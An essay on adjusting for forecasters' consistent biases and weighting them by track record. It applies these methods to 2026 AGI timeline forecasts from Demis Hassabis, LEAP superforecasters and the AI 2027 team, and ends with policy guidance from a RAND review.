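Some forecasters are wrong in a regular way. If Ben's events always take twice as long as he predicts, he is still very useful, because we can double his waiting times. Discarding him would waste whatever he knows about the order of events. The correction is:

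Corrected wait = stated wait × (past actual waits / past predicted waits)

AI Futures Project compared its own scenario, AI 2027, with actual progress. The scenario put the advance from fully automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. The group first estimated that actual progress was moving at 65% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at this rate the advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. It also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pointed to even later dates.

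Their later working figure of 75% would move the window to between August 2027 and December 2028. But in November, METR's evidence put AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone still moving the scenario's dates later to forecast that contribution would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

The main danger of correcting for a forecaster's consistent bias is that the correction works only while the forecaster's habits and the trend both stay the same, and AI trends have changed often. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Suppose a forecaster keeps using 210 days, and in 2025 we start multiplying his predicted waits by 135/210, or 0.64. We would cut his forecast for five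 more doublings from 1,050 days to 675. If growth then returned to its old rate, our corrected forecast would be more than a year too early.

Forecasters also correct themselves. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had fixed the two mistakes that made his early forecasts too low, so a reader who raises Todd's later forecasts to offset those mistakes would be correcting for them twice.

The superforecasters' views may have changed too. In the XPT they expected less of AI than the experts did, but in 2026 they gave an earlier date for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they also gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, while the experts gave 62%. A correction based on the gap between the groups in 2022 is probably out of date, although expecting more harm isn't the same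 as expecting faster progress.

### Three dates for AGI

In 2026, a company leader, a panel of superforecasters and a team using a trend model gave very different dates for AI that can do most of what human minds can do. They also defined the milestone differently.

| Forecast | Milestone | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, October | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
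| LEAP superforecasters, spring | Panel agrees that a commercial system beats strong professionals at nearly all office-type tasks, at limited cost | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI 2027's forecasters, November | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 |

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his AGI forecast quickly during 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and in October he said two to three. Between June and October, the end of his range moved from mid-2031 to late 2029, so the four months that passed explain only a small part of the drop from five years to three.

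The relevant past questions are company leaders' other dated promises. Todd's rule multiplies a leader's stated wait by between one and three, so two to three years becomes two to nine, or late 2028 to late 2035. The rule is based on claims about the next six months, which makes it a weak guide to claims about several years. It also describes leaders in general, and Hassabis may be more or less accurate than most.

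His revisions add a little evidence. He told an interviewer that he was moving his date "nearer and nearer". Someone who expects to keep moving a forecast in one direction should make the whole change now, so either he doesn't expect further changes or his stated date is later than the one he believes. Two revisions aren't enough to tell which is true.

Demis Hassabis's standard for success also remains a matter of judgment. To pass his proposed "Einstein test", a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). AI could do nearly all office work and still fail this test.

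The superforecasters' median date of 2047 for AGI applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave that an 80% chance, so the superforecasters' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, not 50%. For the experts, whose median was 2050, the Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition. Including the 20% chance that the condition isn't met moves the date by which the experts give a 50% chance to about 2057.

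The most similar past questions are those about AI outcomes in the XPT and LEAP, where superforecasters and experts both expected progress later than it came. Correcting that shared error is more important than weighting the groups by their XPT records. Weighting doesn't help, because the experts, who did better in the XPT, now give the later date. Favoring them by 2.8 to 1 would move the combined date from 2047 to 2049.

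FrontierMath shows how large that correction might be. LEAP's median expert expected AI to take about five years to score 75% on the benchmark, and it took about one. The superforecasters usually gave similar answers. They expected AGI to take 21 years, and dividing that by five would give 2030. But this is evidence from only one benchmark, so the correction should be less than fivefold.

| Share of the correction applied | Wait divided by | Date |
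|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5 | 2030 |
| Half, on a logarithmic scale | 2.2 | 2035 |
| 13%, as for 20 correlated questions | 1.2 | 2043 |

The record supports an earlier date than 2047, but it doesn't show which row to use. That depends on whether we think office work resembles a mathematics test. It may not, since an employee has to handle unclear instructions and months-long projects, and the panel's definition also limits what the system can cost.

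Another reason to be suspicious of a date 21 years away is that it fits an old pattern, described by Sarma and colleagues, in which people put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. The evidence for this pattern comes from a small set of predictions. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the public forecast on Metaculus was 2033 in February 2026, with nearly 2,000 responses. The two dates aren't directly comparable, because the Metaculus definition requires robotic skills but not the ability to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights.

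AI 2027's forecasters use a model that extends measured trends until AI can take over programming and then AI research. Their August forecasts for an automated coder show how much the results depend on judgment, even when three people share the same model.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
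| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of the inputs shows how to correct for bias. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that AI's speedup of their programming rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Employees probably exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, that factor cancels out when we calculate how fast the gain is growing. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the gain doubled about every two months using the raw figures, and every 3.5 months after allowing for an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly because he gave informal weight to the judgment of two colleagues who thought growth was slower.

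The group's earlier predictions are the relevant record for judging its November forecast, and most of them ran about 25% too fast. Applying that correction would move the forecast date from the end of 2027 to about May 2028. But the group had also greatly underestimated how quickly AI research would speed up, and the new forecast depends on that speedup. Because the group has erred in both directions, widening the forecast's range is easier to defend than moving its date later.

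No past result has tested the largest remaining question, which is whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research would also master other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirms METR's findings but points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. Such an AI might still lack the data it needs for other work, in which case the model could be right about AI researchers in 2027 but wrong about all the later developments it predicts. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause would make the date later without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

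After these adjustments, the three forecasts are still years apart, but all of them give a real chance of such a system in the early 2030s.

### Objections to weighting by record

If we compare people only on questions they both answered, the ratio rule largely prevents them from improving their records by answering easy questions, which critics complain forecasters can do. Suppose Ada gives 99% to something nearly certain and Ben gives 98%. If it happens, the ratio is 1.01 and Ada's record hardly changes.

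But the rule doesn't help if the organisers choose poor questions. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that tournaments need clear, checkable questions, while real decisions are messy, so accuracy in tournaments depends on the kind of question asked. Alur and colleagues add that some forecasting contests include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, and that skill in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another. This is a good reason to leave such questions out when the dispute is about AI.

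Graders can also distort a record through the claims they select. AI Forecast Ledger, which logs the most attention-grabbing predictions, listed three unsettled forecasts as on track in September 2026. If those three succeed, the success rate of its settled forecasts will rise from 20% (one of five) to 50% (four of eight) without any change in the forecasters' judgment.

A more serious worry is that weighting forecasters by their track record rewards whoever benefited from the last surprise. Someone who learned from the XPT's AI results to trust specialists would have done worse on carbon capture, where the experts were more over-optimistic than the superforecasters. Shrinkage and counting related surprises only once reduce this problem but don't remove it, because every AI record since 2021 comes from a period of mostly rapid progress.

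Others object that we should judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them, and they are right when we can check the argument ourselves. Tadepalli's point about METR's evidence doesn't depend on his track record, since anyone can see that the evidence comes from a study of AI research. But Kokotajlo's choice of a five-month doubling time rests on his judgment of several conflicting sources. Readers who can't repeat that work have little basis for judging his choice except the accuracy of his earlier estimates.

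Judging an argument also takes skill, and confident readers have found many wrong arguments persuasive. In 2024, for example, it was easy to explain why AI wouldn't solve famous mathematical problems for decades. Track records should therefore count most on near-term questions that resemble past ones, and arguments should count more as questions become less like those forecasters have been tested on.

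### What published guidance recommends

The fullest official-style guidance is the RAND Corporation's 2026 review. In it, Sarma and colleagues write that nobody knows whether knowledge of AI or forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI, and that there is no empirical basis for weighting one against the other. The second claim is a little too strong, because the XPT's results provide some basis, although odds of 2.8 to 1 on four related benchmarks and contests are far from enough to produce a formula for AGI.

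The review proposes tournaments with separate records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, so that those who do best could receive more weight.

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat trends in computing power, levels of investment and the general shift towards earlier forecast dates as robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. They also suggest signs that should make people who forecast late dates reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research.

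Their policy advice depends on how much harm a late response would do. They want security measures to assume the earlier plausible dates, because a dangerous system poses a risk as soon as it exists. Governments can base support for workers on measured job losses, but they need to build the programs beforehand. Research funding and training should continue regardless of the forecasts.

This approach makes many disputes about forecasters unnecessary. Suppose a sceptic gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030, an enthusiast gives 60%, and a safety measure would prevent a $20 billion loss if AGI came by then. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both should support it, whatever their track records. If it costs $6 billion, the threshold rises to 30%, and the decision depends on how much weight each forecast gets. Weighting them equally gives an average of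 35%, which justifies the measure, but giving the sceptic three times as much weight as the enthusiast gives 22.5%, which does not.
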